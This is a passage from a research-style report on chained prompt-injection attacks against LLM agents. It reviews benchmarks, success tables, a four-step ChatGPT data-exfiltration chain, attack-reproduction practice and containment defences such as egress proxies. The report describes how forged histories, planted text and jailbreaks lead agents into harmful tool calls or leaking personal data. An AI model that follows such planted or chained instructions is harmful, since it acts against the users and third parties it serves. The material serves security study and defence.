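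These rates cover only the last step. The agent under test never made the earlier calls, but the history in its context window showed them as its own. The team argues that a real attacker could fabricate such a history by taking over an account or by using an application that accepts old message logs. That is possible, but it requires more access than a chat window provides. Unlike the forged history in the coupon attack, this one occupies the user and assistant turns, where a model has good reason to treat it as genuine.

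The attacker also knew which tools and data the simulation contained. GPT-4.1 judged attacks that it had planned itself, and human validation of its verdicts was left for later work.

For comparison, the team tried a single request for the same final goal, without the history. On the 390 cases, this worked 72.8 percent of the time, against 95.1 percent for the full attack. The 22-point gap overstates the effect of the history, because the full attack had up to three attempts at the last step and the single request had one. Across the eight models, the second and third attempts added 11 points on average.

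A smaller test is closer to what an outsider could do. GPT-4.1 worked with real MCP servers for files and a web browser, and the attacker saw only the tool descriptions. The attack succeeded on 35.5 percent of the 32 tasks (roughly 11) with a chain that the system had prepared and verified, and on 12.5 percent (four) when the planner improvised from the goal alone. The tasks differed from those in the simulations, so the fall from 95 to 35 percent doesn't show how much the attacker's inside knowledge helped.

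### A defence that wears off

As a defence, Li and colleagues also wrote a system prompt passage instructing the agent to consider the whole conversation before each tool call, list who could be affected, and refuse if the harm outweighs the benefit. The table shows attack success with and without this passage.

| Model | No defence, first message | No defence, third message | With defence, first message | With defence, third message |
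| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 87.4% | 93.4% | 58.6% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 85.3% | 93.2% | 71.0% | 79.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 80.7% | 91.3% | 70.6% | 80.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.9% | 94.0% | 78.1% | 86.3% |

The defence looked strong at first on GPT-4.1 but lost most of its effect within two more messages, ending with a rate 7 points below the undefended one. On the other three models, the initial effect was smaller but more of it remained, and their final rates were 8 to 14 points below their undefended rates.

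ToolShield, a method from another team, lost less of its effect over successive messages. It turns records of earlier attacks in the same environment into safety guidelines for the system prompt. With these guidelines in place, attacks on GPT-4.1 still succeeded 68.5 percent of the time after the first message and 78.1 percent after the third. A business would first need such records for its own tools.

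When Li and colleagues gave the planner the exact text of the defence and instructions to get past it, final success fell by 7 to 10 points. The planner began to argue with the defence instead of letting the conversation continue naturally, which gave the agent new reasons to refuse. The researchers conclude that the attack's strength comes from the sequence rather than from clever wording. That may be right, but the drop is less reassuring than it looks. An attacker can always ignore information that doesn't help, so the drop mainly reflects the planner's poor judgement.

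### Why a hostile user differs from a hostile stranger

In STAC, the attacker is the user. The agent is supposed to obey the user's requests, so even a perfect record of where they came from would not flag them. The victim is someone else who depends on the same account or files. A stranger who plants text in a web page or email faces an extra obstacle, because the agent must first treat that text as an instruction. Li and colleagues left this kind of attack, called indirect prompt injection, to future work, so their 91 percent figure does not cover it.

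*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of attacker on the same models. The hostile user followed the STAC method and had up to 20 turns to lead the agent through a chain of tool calls. The hostile stranger split a harmful task into steps and planted text at several points in what the agent read. This text included invented intermediate steps that made the harmful one seem relevant to the user's request. The study compared the stranger's attack with a single planted message from an older benchmark.

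| Model | Hostile user, chained calls | Stranger, one planted message | Stranger, several planted steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 94.1% | 62.5% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 94.6% | 2.1% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.9% | 41.0% | 43.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 ignored the stranger every time but carried out 73% of the user's chains. The columns are not strictly comparable because the user had more turns and partly different tasks, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

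The team first confirmed that GPT-5.1 consistently refused the harmful tasks when asked directly. It then completed 94.6 percent of the tasks in that category through chains of harmless-looking calls. This is stronger evidence for the effect of splitting a task than the STAC comparison, in which the direct request often worked anyway. The attack also seems to have led the agent through the whole sequence live, since successful chains on the open model Qwen 3 took 8.5 turns on average.

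*AgentLAB* reports that Llama Guard, a filter that classifies prompts, cut the chained attack's success rate from 94.6 to 48.6 percent on GPT-5.1 and from 95.9 to 49.0 percent on Gemini 3 Flash. This raises doubt about how harmless the separate requests look, because a prompt filter should have had almost no effect if they all looked harmless. Either these requests were more obviously harmful than those in STAC, where the judge rated fewer than 2 percent as harmful, or the filter also blocks many legitimate requests, which attack success rates don't measure.

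### Text in one business application, action in another

*AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) puts the attacker outside the conversation, like the texter in the coupon case. The hostile text is in something the agent reads for an honest user, such as an email, a calendar invitation or a customer record.

The benchmark, published in June 2026, covers 24 integrations, including Gmail, Slack, Salesforce, Jira and Google Drive. The tests used mock versions that return the same kinds of data as the real services, so they touched no live accounts. The 215 scenarios exploit gaps in what the user authorised. For example, the owner of the crockery shop might ask the assistant to send a summary to "the supplier" without giving an address, and a planted note would provide the wrong one.

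Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote new hostile text for each run. It had up to five attempts per scenario and could revise the text after reading the judge's verdict on the previous attempt. Haiku was also the judge, but GPT-5.4 rejudged 178 attempts and in 92.1 percent of them agreed with Haiku on whether harm had occurred.

The attack at least partly succeeded in 32.1 percent of scenarios on Claude Sonnet 4.6, 63.7 to 72.6 percent on three versions of GPT-5.4, 79.5 percent on Claude Haiku 4.5, and 78.6 to 81.4 percent on three Gemini 3 and 3.1 models.

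The rates also cover only hard cases. Dingeto and Leeney generated 1,731 candidate scenarios and kept only those in which the attack had at least partly succeeded against Haiku 4.5. They therefore call the rates upper bounds and rely on the ranking of the models. But the selection was biased only against Haiku, so Haiku's place in the ranking isn't reliable either. They attribute the 47-point gap between Haiku and Sonnet 4.6 to alignment training, but some of it probably comes from the selection.

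The attacks counted as successes also do quite different kinds of harm. In 92 of the 215 scenarios, the agent only had to repeat the attacker's link in its answer to the user, much like the phishing message in the bunq app. In a separate run on Haiku with 96 of the scenarios and three attempts each, the link attack succeeded 90.0 percent of the time. Redirecting a message or assignment to a recipient the attacker chose succeeded 45.5 percent of the time (10 of 22 scenarios). The second figure is more relevant to an owner worried about misdirected invoices.

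Users may be able to prevent some of these attacks by stating explicit limits in their requests. When a request set a limit, such as changing a description and nothing else, attempts to make the agent exceed it succeeded 0 to 2 percent of the time on every model. The number of runs behind that figure is unclear, because the other types of attack already account for all 215 scenarios.

The test closest to a multi-component attack used 50 further scenarios. In each, the agent read hostile text in one integration, and the attack succeeded if the agent made a change in a different one. Haiku 4.5 did so in 34 of the 50 (68 percent, 95 percent confidence interval 54 to 80 percent), with up to three attempts per scenario. No other model was tested. An appendix of the same paper, presumably out of date, lists 49 such scenarios and defers the experiments to a later version.

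Haiku's 68.0 percent is lower than its 79.5 percent on the main set, but the difference doesn't show that crossing between integrations makes an attack harder. The main set allowed five attempts instead of three and consisted of scenarios in which Haiku had already failed. Some of those scenarios also cross between integrations, as in the paper's worked example, where the agent reads a Salesforce record and sends an email through Gmail.

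### What the guard adds and costs

Dingeto and Leeney trained a small classifier, AgentRedGuard, on records from the benchmark. The classifier checks each tool response before it reaches the agent and blocks any that appear to contain an attack.

The defense was tested on scenarios in which the attack had worked at least once without it. On Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, the attack's success rate fell from 86–88 percent to 10–11 percent. The defense added little delay, taking 39 milliseconds to process a typical tool response on one core of an ordinary processor. Four existing open-source guards detected between 0 and 9.8 percent of the same kind of attack, but their developers had not trained them on tool responses.

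The false alarm rate is harder to estimate. The guard flagged none of 110 realistic harmless responses, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 2.7 percent. At that rate, an assistant that reads 50 responses a day would have at least one false alarm on about three days out of four, and at a tenth of that rate, on roughly one day in eight. Dingeto and Leeney don't report how often the agent still finished the user's task with the guard running, so it is unknown how much work is lost.

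The guard recognised 88.2 percent of the 220 hostile responses that Haiku had read in the scenarios that crossed between integrations, although the guard had not been trained on any such chains. The researchers measured this on recorded runs and did not test how many attacks the guard would stop in the live chain.

A more serious limit is that the attacker adapted to the agent but not to the guard, because the defended runs reused hostile text from the undefended ones. The guard recognises recurring surface features in text that language models wrote for this benchmark. When attackers from two model families not in its training data wrote the text, detection fell from 99.2 percent to 85.5 and 90.0 percent. An attacker who tried to avoid those features would presumably evade detection more often. The guard is public, so other researchers can examine it, but the benchmark's maintainers keep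 the scenarios private so that they don't end up in training data.

### A birthday in a server log

The chain in Yang, Na and Choi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection*, ran on ChatGPT itself. The three researchers, at Soongsil University in Seoul, had no access to the model's weights, its system prompt or the way the application assembled its context. The attacker controlled one web page, and the chain had four links:

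1. The victim finds the page, sees nothing wrong with it and asks ChatGPT to summarise it.
2. Text that the victim can't see diverts ChatGPT from the summary to the attacker's task.
3. ChatGPT opens a second page, which contains a jailbreak meant to overcome its reluctance to disclose personal data.
4. ChatGPT requests a third web address with the victim's data in it, and the attacker reads the data in the server's log.

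The researchers ran the whole chain on ChatGPT 5.2 with a fictitious person. Their server recorded the three page requests within five seconds, and the last one contained the invented date of birth.

The researchers measured how often only the second link failed, so the study can't identify the weakest link. They tested it on ChatGPT 5.3 in Korean. A known injection technique succeeded in 4 of 136 attempts, while their own succeeded in 121 of 168, or 72 percent. That rate assumes the attacker correctly predicts what the victim will ask ChatGPT to do with the page, and the researchers noticed that small changes of tone affected the result.

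The third link in the chain, the jailbreak, may be the weakest. Yang and colleagues added it because chatbots often reject a direct request to put personal information into a web address, and they warn that the whole chain depends on how well it works. The first link requires a person to find the page and submit it, and nobody tested whether real people would.

### Multiplying the links

Leave the victim aside, and let p1 be the probability that the injection takes hold. Let p2 be the probability that the jailbreak works once the injection has taken hold, and p3 the probability that the web request goes out once both have worked. All three must succeed, so the chain succeeds with probability

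p1 × p2 × p3

If p1 is the measured 0.72 and the other two probabilities are given invented values of 0.5 and 0.9, the result is 0.72 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.324, or about one attempt in three. With the known injection technique, the result would fall to about 1.3 percent.

Long chains can be fragile because the success rates of their links multiply. Three links that each work 90 percent of the time succeed together 73 percent of the time, six links 53 percent, and ten links 35 percent. Halving any one link's success rate also halves the chain's, so a defender doesn't have to find the weakest link.

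Each step's probability must be conditional on the steps before it. A tester would get a success rate of 72.8 percent for the final STAC request on its own and 95.1 percent after the earlier steps, though extra attempts account for part of the difference. Multiplying rates from separate tests can therefore underestimate the success of a chain in which each step prepares the next. STAC overestimates the chain's success, because its prepared history in effect sets the probability of every step before the last to 1. If an agent carried out each of five harmless requests 98 percent of the time and then the harmful one 91.2 percent of the time, the six-step chain would succeed in about 82 percent of attempts.

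Attacks are getting longer, even if the added length makes them fragile. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) describes how prompt injection grew in three years from isolated exploits into multistep attacks that resemble malware. One likely reason is that extra steps reach things a short attack can't. The injection alone would only have spoiled ChatGPT's summary, and the attacker needed the other steps to get the birthday.

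Attackers can also choose among chains. An attacker who can rehearse on his own copy of an application simply uses the chain that works best there. One who can try several gains in the same way as one who repeats a single attack. With k independent chains that each succeed with probability q, the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − q)^k

If four chains each had a 32.4 percent chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that at least one worked would be 79 percent. The crockery shop's assistant has twelve pairs of channel and tool. Even if each pair had only a 5 percent chance, on the same assumption, the chance that at least one worked would be 46 percent.

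Assuming that the chains are independent can overstate the attacker's chance of success, since chains often share a link. Suppose all four chains start from the same injection, which succeeds 72 percent of the time, and differ only afterwards. The attacker's chance of success is then 65 percent instead of 79, and adding more continuations can't raise it above 72 percent. A defender gains most by strengthening a link that many chains share. The formula also leaves out the risk that failed attempts may alert the victim.

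### Whether chaining helps the attacker

How much an attacker gains from splitting a task into steps depends on the obstacle. Splitting helps when the obstacle is the model's recognition of harm. In *AgentLAB*, GPT-5.1 refused the tasks when given them whole but completed most of them when they were split. When a third party planted the injections in the same benchmark, using several steps instead of one planted message raised the success rate by 17 points on GPT-4o and 19 points on GPT-5.1, but by only two on Gemini 3 Flash and not at all on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

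Part of that gain may come from better wording, because the single message was a fixed, familiar template, while an automated attacker revised the steps as it went. Jiang and colleagues varied the number of turns and the number of revision rounds separately on GPT-4o and Qwen 3, and found that adding turns mattered more.

When the model already complies, adding a step only gives the attack another chance to fail. This would explain why a third stage lowered average success in the study of 114 malicious servers. Neither *AgentRedBench* nor the privacy study can show whether chaining helps or hurts, because neither compared a chained attack with a single-step attack towards the same goal.

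### Newer models and newer tests

In *AgentLAB*, multistep injections by a third party succeeded 79.9 percent of the time against GPT-4o and 21.5 percent against GPT-5.1. The success rate of attack chains by a hostile user barely changed, at 94.1 percent against GPT-4o and 94.6 percent against GPT-5.1. Training a model to treat tool output as untrusted would produce this pattern, because that training does not address attacks by the user.

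Comparisons across benchmarks are much less reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never followed the stranger's instructions in *AgentLAB*, while the later Sonnet 4.6 failed in 32.1 percent of the *AgentRedBench* scenarios. The newer model is not necessarily weaker, because *AgentRedBench* used subtler text, counted partial successes and kept only scenarios in which another Claude model had already failed. The smallest version of GPT-5.4 had the lowest attack success rate in its family on *AgentRedBench*, so larger models were not consistently more resistant there either.

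Tests on newer models have begun to appear, but they don't measure chained attacks. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the security firm Gray Swan replayed 85 recorded agent sessions and inserted hostile text from an automated attacker. Each attack had a goal that the model could accomplish in a single turn. The attacker had trained against Claude models, and the report advises caution in comparing different models' results.

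*Chaining Skills to Hijack LLM Agents* (October 2026) studies chains of "skills" rather than tools. Skills are packages of instructions that an agent loads for particular tasks. The paper reports high success rates on six models for four families of attack that aim at a specific harmful action. A fifth family makes the agent do unnecessary work, which raised average token use per task to between 2.2 and 36.4 times the normal amount, depending on the model. The user would normally pay for those tokens.

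## How such attacks are reproduced

A tester reproduces a multi-component attack by rebuilding the application that failed and trying the attack on it again. Researchers do this to check a published claim, and application owners do it to find out whether theirs have the same weakness. The tester must own the system or have permission to attack it. The owner of the crockery shop could run a second copy of the assistant with invented customers, a spare phone number and a payment account in test mode, where a refund moves no real money.

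A test copy of an application can behave differently from the live system. If the payment service labels its records as test data, that label becomes part of the model's input and may make the model more likely to generate a refund. Testing on a live system has other limits. Positive Security's testers never showed the whole attack on the business bank because they were wary of sending hostile transfers. Testers also need permission for each component, and the shop's owner is allowed to attack the shop's assistant but not the messaging company's servers.

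### What a failed repeat means

To check the original result, a tester should keep everything the same. To check a fix, the tester should apply it and change nothing else, then let the attacker respond. To find out whether another application has the same flaw, the tester has to switch to that application and usually rewrite the attack to suit it.

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) had language models attack one another in 21 invented scenarios with no real tools. They saved the messages from 62 successful attacks and replayed each set three times against each of three models. The replays worked 67.2 percent of the time against the attack's original target and 11.8 percent of the time against the other two models.

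Attacks known to have worked once failed about a third of the time when repeated on the same model, so a single failed repeat is weak evidence that the original report was wrong. A failed replay on a different model is also weak evidence that that model is safe. Messages written against Gemini 2.5 Pro worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114 replays, but attackers who wrote new messages for GPT-5.4 succeeded in 9.5 percent of their contests.

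### What a tester has to record

Any of the following can change the result of a test:

| What to record | How it can change the result |
| --- | --- |
| Model version, date and sampling settings | A provider can put a new model behind an old name |
| System prompt | An added rule can stop one attack and not another |
| Client and server versions | BeyondMachines reports a flaw in the iMessage connector that affects only versions before 0.1.9 |
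| Tool permissions | A restricted Stripe key may not allow coupons at all |
| Confirmation settings | With automatic approval, no dialog appears |
| Account state, including memory | The WhatsApp attack could take only chats that the assistant had already fetched |
| Order of messages and restarts | The fact-of-the-day server was harmless on its first launch |
| Number of attempts, and whether each began a new conversation | One success in one try and one success in 200 support different conclusions |
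| Success criterion | Creating a coupon, sending out its code and redeeming it are three different results |

Reproducing an attack requires as much care in matching the software around the model as in matching the model itself. Jain and colleagues also ran a competition in which every team used the same small open model, gpt-oss-20b, and wrote its own software around it. Attack success rates against the best and worst defending programs differed by 26.5 percentage points.

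Published records are often incomplete. Promptfoo's *Chained Tool-Use Injections* (2025), the testing vendor's database entry for the STAC attack, follows good practice by giving dated versions for several models. But it reports a success rate of over 90 percent without the number of attempts, which readers have to look up in the STAC paper.

Even with a complete record of an attack, a tester may not be able to reproduce it on a hosted model. The model runs on the provider's computers, and the provider can change its default settings or filters without telling anyone. In a consumer product, the provider can also change the system prompt. If an old attack fails, the provider may have fixed the flaw or made an unrelated change that happened to block this wording, or nothing may have changed and the attack failed by chance. Providers have a reason not to disclose fixes, because the details can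 help attackers get around them.

Some results can't be repeated once a product or model is withdrawn. OpenAI set a withdrawal date for the Atlas browser in the same month that Zenity presented its attacks on it. Quarkslab had to rebuild its attack around a different model because the original was no longer available. Jain and colleagues kept their transcripts, so others can at least inspect what the models generated. Tests on models with public weights are easier to repeat, because a tester can keep an unchanged copy of the model.

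### Success per attempt and over many attempts

If an attack succeeds s times in n attempts, its success rate per attempt is p = s/n. An attacker who can keep trying cares more about the success rate over k attempts, which is the probability that at least one of them works. If the attempts are independent, the formula is the same as for several chains:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p = 1 percent, the chance of at least one success in k = 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. After 299 attempts, it passes 95 percent. This is why Willison says "99% is a failing grade" in application security.

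A defence that cuts p from 1 percent to 0.1 percent raises the number of attempts needed for the same 63 percent chance of success from 100 to about 1,000. How much that helps depends on the channel the attacker uses. The shop's owner would probably notice a thousand strange text messages, but an attacker can put up a thousand web pages without alerting anyone in particular.

Real attempts are often not independent, most obviously because attackers learn from failure. In the contests that Jain and colleagues ran, the attacking model had up to 15 attempts and received the target's response to each. The first attempt never worked on Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4 and worked 1.0 percent of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Within 15 attempts, the success rates rose to 7.9 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, 9.5 percent for GPT-5.4 and 16.8 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

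That rise doesn't prove that learning mattered, because 15 independent attempts with a 1 percent chance each would succeed at least once 14 percent of the time. A separate control in three of the scenarios gives stronger evidence. An attacker that could see its earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests, while one that couldn't see them won none of 36 with the same number of attempts.

The target's memory also affects the success rate, which fell from 57.4 to 31.5 percent when the target kept earlier attempts in its context window instead of starting afresh each time. A hundred attempts in one conversation are therefore a different test from a hundred separate conversations, and a shop that receives texts over several days may be closer to the case of separate conversations.

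The formula is also wrong when p is an average over targets that differ in vulnerability. Suppose half of all shop assistants always resist a certain attack and the other half give way to 2 percent of attempts. The average success rate is 1 percent, but 100 attempts against a randomly chosen shop have only a 43 percent chance of succeeding, because in half the shops no number of attempts will work. Benchmark averages can hide larger differences. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.9 percent of contests overall but 9 of 15 in a scenario where it had to keep a password secret. In a larger follow-up, it lost 38 of 60 contests in the password scenario and none of 60 in a scenario built on a forged claim of authority, where Gemini lost 47.

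### A shared test environment

To compare models or defences, researchers need to run the same attacks on the same tasks, and many use the benchmark *AgentDojo* for this. Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer, who wrote up the WhatsApp experiments, helped to build it. *AgentDojo* (2024) originally contained 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts over 900 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal, presumably because the benchmark has grown, so the version of *AgentDojo* belongs in the record too.

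*AgentDojo* simulates four settings: an office with email, calendar and files, a bank account, a travel booking service and a Slack workspace. Each test gives the agent a legitimate task and places hostile text where text from outsiders would normally appear, such as the body of an email. When the agent has finished, code rather than a second model checks the simulated accounts for changes such as a transfer of money. *AgentDojo* also gives the agent the attacker's goal as a plain request from the user, because an agent that is unable to carry out the goal could otherwise appear secure.

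*AgentDojo* also makes it easy to change one condition at a time. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) put the same hostile text either in a tool's output or in its description and ran both versions on 13 models. Gemini 3 Flash followed the text 8.8 percent of the time when it was in the output and 74.6 percent when it was in the description. GPT-4.1 showed the opposite pattern, at 54.9 and 6.8 percent. In 35 of the 78 possible pairs of models, the model that was safer in one test was more vulnerable in the other.

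This is close to the experiment needed to test Invariant Labs' guess about tool outputs, and it suggests that neither location is stronger in general. The averages across all the models were 37.5 percent for outputs and 31.5 percent for descriptions. The wording was identical in both locations, and it may have suited one better than the other.

For most of the models, testing only tool outputs would have missed little (a median of 1.4 percentage points), but it would have missed 65.8 points on Gemini 3 Flash and 29.4 on GPT-5.4. A model's weaker location in three of the settings correctly predicted its weaker location in the fourth 76.9 percent of the time. A tester with little time could therefore try both locations on a few tasks and then concentrate on the weaker one.

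*AgentDojo* is a limited model of attacks on Claude Desktop or Cursor because it simulates the tools. Its results don't cover a real connector's labels or a real approval dialog. A newer environment, AgentDyn, has longer tasks involving shopping, GitHub and daily life. According to *StepGuard* (2026), AgentDyn also includes helpful instructions from third parties, so an agent that ignores all instructions in tool outputs will fail some legitimate tasks.

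### Why a fixed attack overstates a defence

Suppose the shop's owner installs a filter, replays the text message that caused the bad refund, and sees no refund. The owner now knows that the filter stops that message, but not whether it would stop others the attacker could write.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The team attacked the defences with methods that revised the hostile text after each failure, and also held a competition with more than 500 human participants. Attack success rates rose above 90 percent for most of the 12 defences.

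Some of the defences had been tested on *AgentDojo*. Two methods that depend on how the application arranges or marks the prompt let through as little as 1 percent of the benchmark's fixed attacks but over 95 percent of the adaptive ones. A model trained to resist injections let through 2 percent of the fixed attacks and 96 percent of the adaptive ones. Researchers often develop a defence using known attacks, so a low success rate for those attacks partly measures how well the defence recognises them.

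The adaptive figures also need careful interpretation. Nasr and colleagues deliberately allowed a great deal of computing power, and against some filters the attacker could see the filter's confidence score, which a stranger texting the shop could not. The figures measure whether a long search ended in success, not the chance that a single message works. The automated search also missed attacks that people found. On a selected subset of tests, it succeeded 69 percent of the time, while the human participants together succeeded every time.

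Replaying the old attack is still worth doing because it can show that a fix doesn't work. The next step is to have an attacker try to break the application both with and without the fix. Jain and colleagues did this with one added paragraph that told the target to trust the original task over later text that contradicted it. Over six scenarios, attacks succeeded in 110 of 270 contests without the paragraph and 70 of 270 with it. Successes fell from 23 of 90 to none in two scenarios that used forged authority but stayed at 18 of 45 in the password scenario, so an owner who had tested only forged authority would have thought the problem was solved.

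A test of a fix should include honest requests as well, since an assistant that refuses everything would pass any attack test.

### An open application built to fail

In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) released TicketOracle, a deliberately vulnerable application that other testers can run. It is a small concert website whose assistant answers questions about events. The assistant has one tool, which fetches whatever web address the model supplies. The website also has an administration page that accepts requests only from the server. Outsiders can't reach that page, but the assistant can because it runs on the server.

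Four of the attacks came from a user in the chat. They tried to detect services running on the server, read private user records, change data, and change data through a page that returned an empty reply. In the fifth, the attacker planted text in a concert review, and an honest user later asked about the concert. This attack fits the pattern of the coupon case, with a review as the channel and the administration page as the target.

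For most of the attacks, a trial counted as a success only if the assistant made the forbidden request and repeated the result in its answer. For the empty reply, the researchers checked the server's log instead. They ran ten trials per attack on seven models in April 2026, and the table shows how many succeeded. The last column shows the results for the planted review against a stricter system prompt that listed the permitted addresses and told the model to refuse all others.

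| Model | Detect services | Read records | Change data | Change data, empty reply | Planted review, stricter prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 (each) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

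The same application was highly vulnerable with one model and resisted every attempt with another. Qwen3 Coder and DeepSeek R1 followed a hostile user's instructions almost every time but never followed those in the planted review, even under the original prompt. *AgentLAB* found a similar gap between attacks by hostile users and attacks by third parties.

The stricter prompt stopped all four chat attacks on every model. With the planted review, successful attacks fell from 5 in ten trials to none on GPT-oss but rose from 6 to 10 on Llama. This suggests that the rule didn't protect Llama. The list of addresses was only text in the prompt, so Llama had to apply it itself. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian also conclude that the stricter prompt amplified the attack on Llama, but the evidence for this is weaker because they had added text to the review to get past the new rule. A difference of four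 trials in ten would also arise by chance about 9 percent of the time.

The ten trials of each attack ran one after another in a single conversation, so they weren't independent. Claude Opus 4.6's refusals became shorter and firmer as the trials went on. Its ten refusals are therefore weaker evidence of resistance than refusals in ten separate conversations would be, and even that result would be compatible with the attack succeeding about one time in four. Anyone with the code could rerun the test with a new conversation for each trial.

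Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian also tried techniques similar to those in an older study of attacks on databases, but these failed on the newer models. They didn't try to improve the techniques because new jailbreaks were not their subject. The result shows that some well-known wording has stopped working, but not that the weakness is gone.

### What a test tool keeps

Much of the work in repeated testing is bookkeeping. Gupta (2026), in *Jailbreaker*, describes the usual result of manual testing as prompts, screenshots and notes scattered across browser tabs, with no certainty about which prompt produced which answer. His tool, which the security firm SpecterOps has published, stores these items for each run:

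- the configuration of the target model
- the original request and the technique applied to it
- the final prompt that the target received
- the response, with a trace of the steps in between
- the score and how the tool reached it
- a baseline, in which the target receives the request without the technique

Comparing an attack with a baseline shows whether the technique had any effect. In the STAC experiments, for example, a plain request for the harmful goal often worked without the attack chain.

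A tester can run the same set of requests before and after a fix and compare the results. This fixed test has the weakness that Nasr and colleagues exposed, although Jailbreaker also includes techniques that revise the prompt over several rounds. Jailbreaker can use a language model to score the answers, but Nasr and colleagues warn that such judges can also be fooled, so a tester should read at least some of the transcripts.

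Gupta designed the tool around prompts and responses. For a multi-component attack, the tester would probably have to add the connector versions, tool permissions, approval settings and account state to the record by hand.

### How much an outsider could check

The four best-documented cases with a named channel differ greatly in how much of this information their reports supply.

| Case | What an outsider has | What is missing | Could an outsider check it? |
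| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WhatsApp | Named client and server, attack code, full hostile text | Model, software versions, number of attempts | Mostly |
| Stripe coupon | Named model, client and connectors, full hostile text | Connector versions, approval setting, number of attempts | Partly |
| bunq | Named bank, outline of the attack, the bank's confirmation | Model, number of attempts, any way to rebuild the assistant | Very little |
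| Retailer | Outline of five stages | The retailer's name and everything that depends on it | No |

The WhatsApp attack is the easiest to reproduce because Invariant Labs also published code. Ecosyste.ms' *MCP Tool Poisoning Experiments* lists the firm's repository of experimental servers, which includes the WhatsApp attack according to AppSec Adventures' *Experimental Tool Poisoning Attacks via MCP Injection* (2025). A WhatsApp server with the same name as the one in the experiment is also available, and its developer announced it on Hacker News as open source and self-hosted. A tester could run the whole setup with a spare account. The missing model name is still a serious gap because Cursor can run many models, so a failed attempt might only mean that the tester chose a different one.

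The account of the coupon attack on ai-era.pages.dev names the model, Claude Sonnet 4, and the two integrations, iMessage and Stripe. In the discussion under rhavaeis' post of *Claude Jailbroken to Mint Unlimited Stripe Coupons*, one reader could not find the source code for the iMessage connector, but others pointed out that the connector is available in Claude Desktop. In July 2025, a reader with a Mac and a Stripe test account could have tried the attack within a day. Both integrations have changed since, so a failed attempt now would be weak evidence about whether the original worked. The most serious gap in the record is the approval setting, which is unknown.

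The strongest evidence for the bunq attack is that the bank accepted the finding and worked on the repair. Outsiders cannot repeat the test because the bank has changed the assistant, and they would also need its permission. A researcher could build a similar assistant and plant text in its transfer descriptions, but that would only test whether the flaw exists elsewhere. For the retailer's case, the only evidence available to readers is Rein Security's own account.

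## Limiting what a hijacked application can do

No test can show that a model will resist every hostile text, so an application's owner also needs to know how much harm one successful attack could do. That depends largely on the safeguards around the model, which fall into four kinds:

| Safeguard | Where it acts | What it can stop | What it costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model training and filters | On text entering the model, or on its output | Attacks that resemble known ones | False alarms and a short delay |
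| Human confirmation | Between a tool call and the service | Actions that a person recognises as wrong | Interruptions, and attention that fades |
| Limits on permissions | At the key, the tool or the service | Every action beyond the limit | Honest work beyond the limit |
| Limits on outgoing data | At the connection to the outside | Transfers to destinations that nobody approved | Live web access and many integrations |

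Training, filters and confirmation work only if a model or a person notices that something is wrong. Containment limits permissions and outgoing data, and ordinary software enforces those limits whatever the model generates. The drawback is that this software treats an attacker's request and a legitimate one alike. Bullen recommends containment to teams that would otherwise accept the risk or limit their agents' usefulness with overly restrictive policies.

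### How Stripe contains its own agents

Bullen's March 2026 talk was about the agents that Stripe runs itself. Merchants who connect an assistant to their Stripe accounts get different safeguards. According to *Breaking the Lethal Trifecta (Without Ruining Your Agents)*, external communication was the part of the trifecta that Stripe could do without. Stripe had to keep untrusted content because much of a model's usefulness comes from the variety of material people can give it, and many agents also need private data such as support tickets. Stripe restricts outgoing connections for any agent that combines private data with untrusted content, and it requires a person to review sensitive actions.

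Outgoing connections pass through Smokescreen, an egress proxy, a program that relays traffic to the outside world and can refuse it. According to the project's public documentation, Stripe's *Smokescreen*, the proxy identifies each client by its certificate and looks up the requested host on that client's list. The "enforce" setting refuses any host that isn't listed, "report" only warns, and "open" lets everything through.

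Toolshed does a similar job for tool calls. Stripe's *Minions*, an article about the company's coding agents, describes it as a central MCP server with nearly 500 tools and says each agent gets a subset suited to its task. Stripe can also attach rules to the outside services that agents reach through Toolshed. Bullen gave the example of an agent that leaks data by writing it to a public Google Doc. A rule against writing to documents outside Stripe's own accounts would prevent this.

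Developers label each tool to show whether it changes live systems, how sensitive its data is and whether it broadcasts data within the company. The software that runs the agent, rather than the model, uses these labels to determine whether a person must approve a call to the tool.

Stripe also checks agents before release. It applies an "agent" tag to every service that uses a language model. These services are easy to identify because traffic to the models goes through a known proxy. If a developer then tries to give a tagged service outside access, an automated check blocks the change until it passes a stricter review.

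### A coupon request at each point

Suppose the crockery shop's assistant ran on this platform and received the forged message history from the coupon demonstration.

1. Before release, the automated check would find that the assistant uses a language model. Its developer could not give it open access to the internet without the stricter review.
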